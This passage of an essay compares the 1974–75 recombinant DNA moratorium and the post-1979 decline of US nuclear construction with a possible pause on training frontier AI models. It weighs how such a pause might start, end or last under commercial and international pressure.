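In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. Researchers around the world largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, although the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

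The 1974–75 pause in recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months. It was easy to start because it covered only a few kinds of experiment, and most of the laboratories relied on public funders who could enforce it. Scientists could end it easily because they had a specific fear and a practical answer to it, which was to do risky work in sealed laboratories with bacteria too weak to survive outside. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of this research in 1976 but lifted it the following year. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

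The cryptography request resembles Berg's because it concerns a narrow set of experiments. A pause on training frontier models would be harder to start, since companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and no single funder can make them comply. It might also be harder to end safely, because AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, a method that researchers agree would contain a model more capable than the people testing it. Competition could therefore end the pause before anyone had solved the problem that caused it.

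### The decline of nuclear construction

American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs and interest rates were rising. Delays were expensive, because a utility that borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest would owe $1.76 billion after five years without a plant to sell power from.

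The industry was therefore already shrinking when the accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979. The accident released little radiation, but regulators stopped granting operating licenses for about a year and then demanded costly changes. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and did not begin building another new design until the 2010s. Local opposition could also stop a plant. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, because county and state officials would not approve an evacuation plan.

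The decline lasted because nuclear power had become a bad investment and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. France had less coal and gas, and its government was committed to nuclear power. It kept building reactors, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. Even in the United States, nuclear generation more than doubled between 1979 and 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already started.

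Demand for AI is still growing quickly, unlike demand for nuclear power in 1979. But if governments stopped the training of new models, customers could keep using the old ones, so a halt would hurt investors more than the public. An accident would be more likely to cause a lasting halt if it came after a financial crash, when companies had already canceled data centers and had less money to meet new rules. If it came while demand and funding were strong, companies would have more reason to pay for the required changes and resume training, and a government that refused to let them would have to accept that other countries might continue, as France did with nuclear power.
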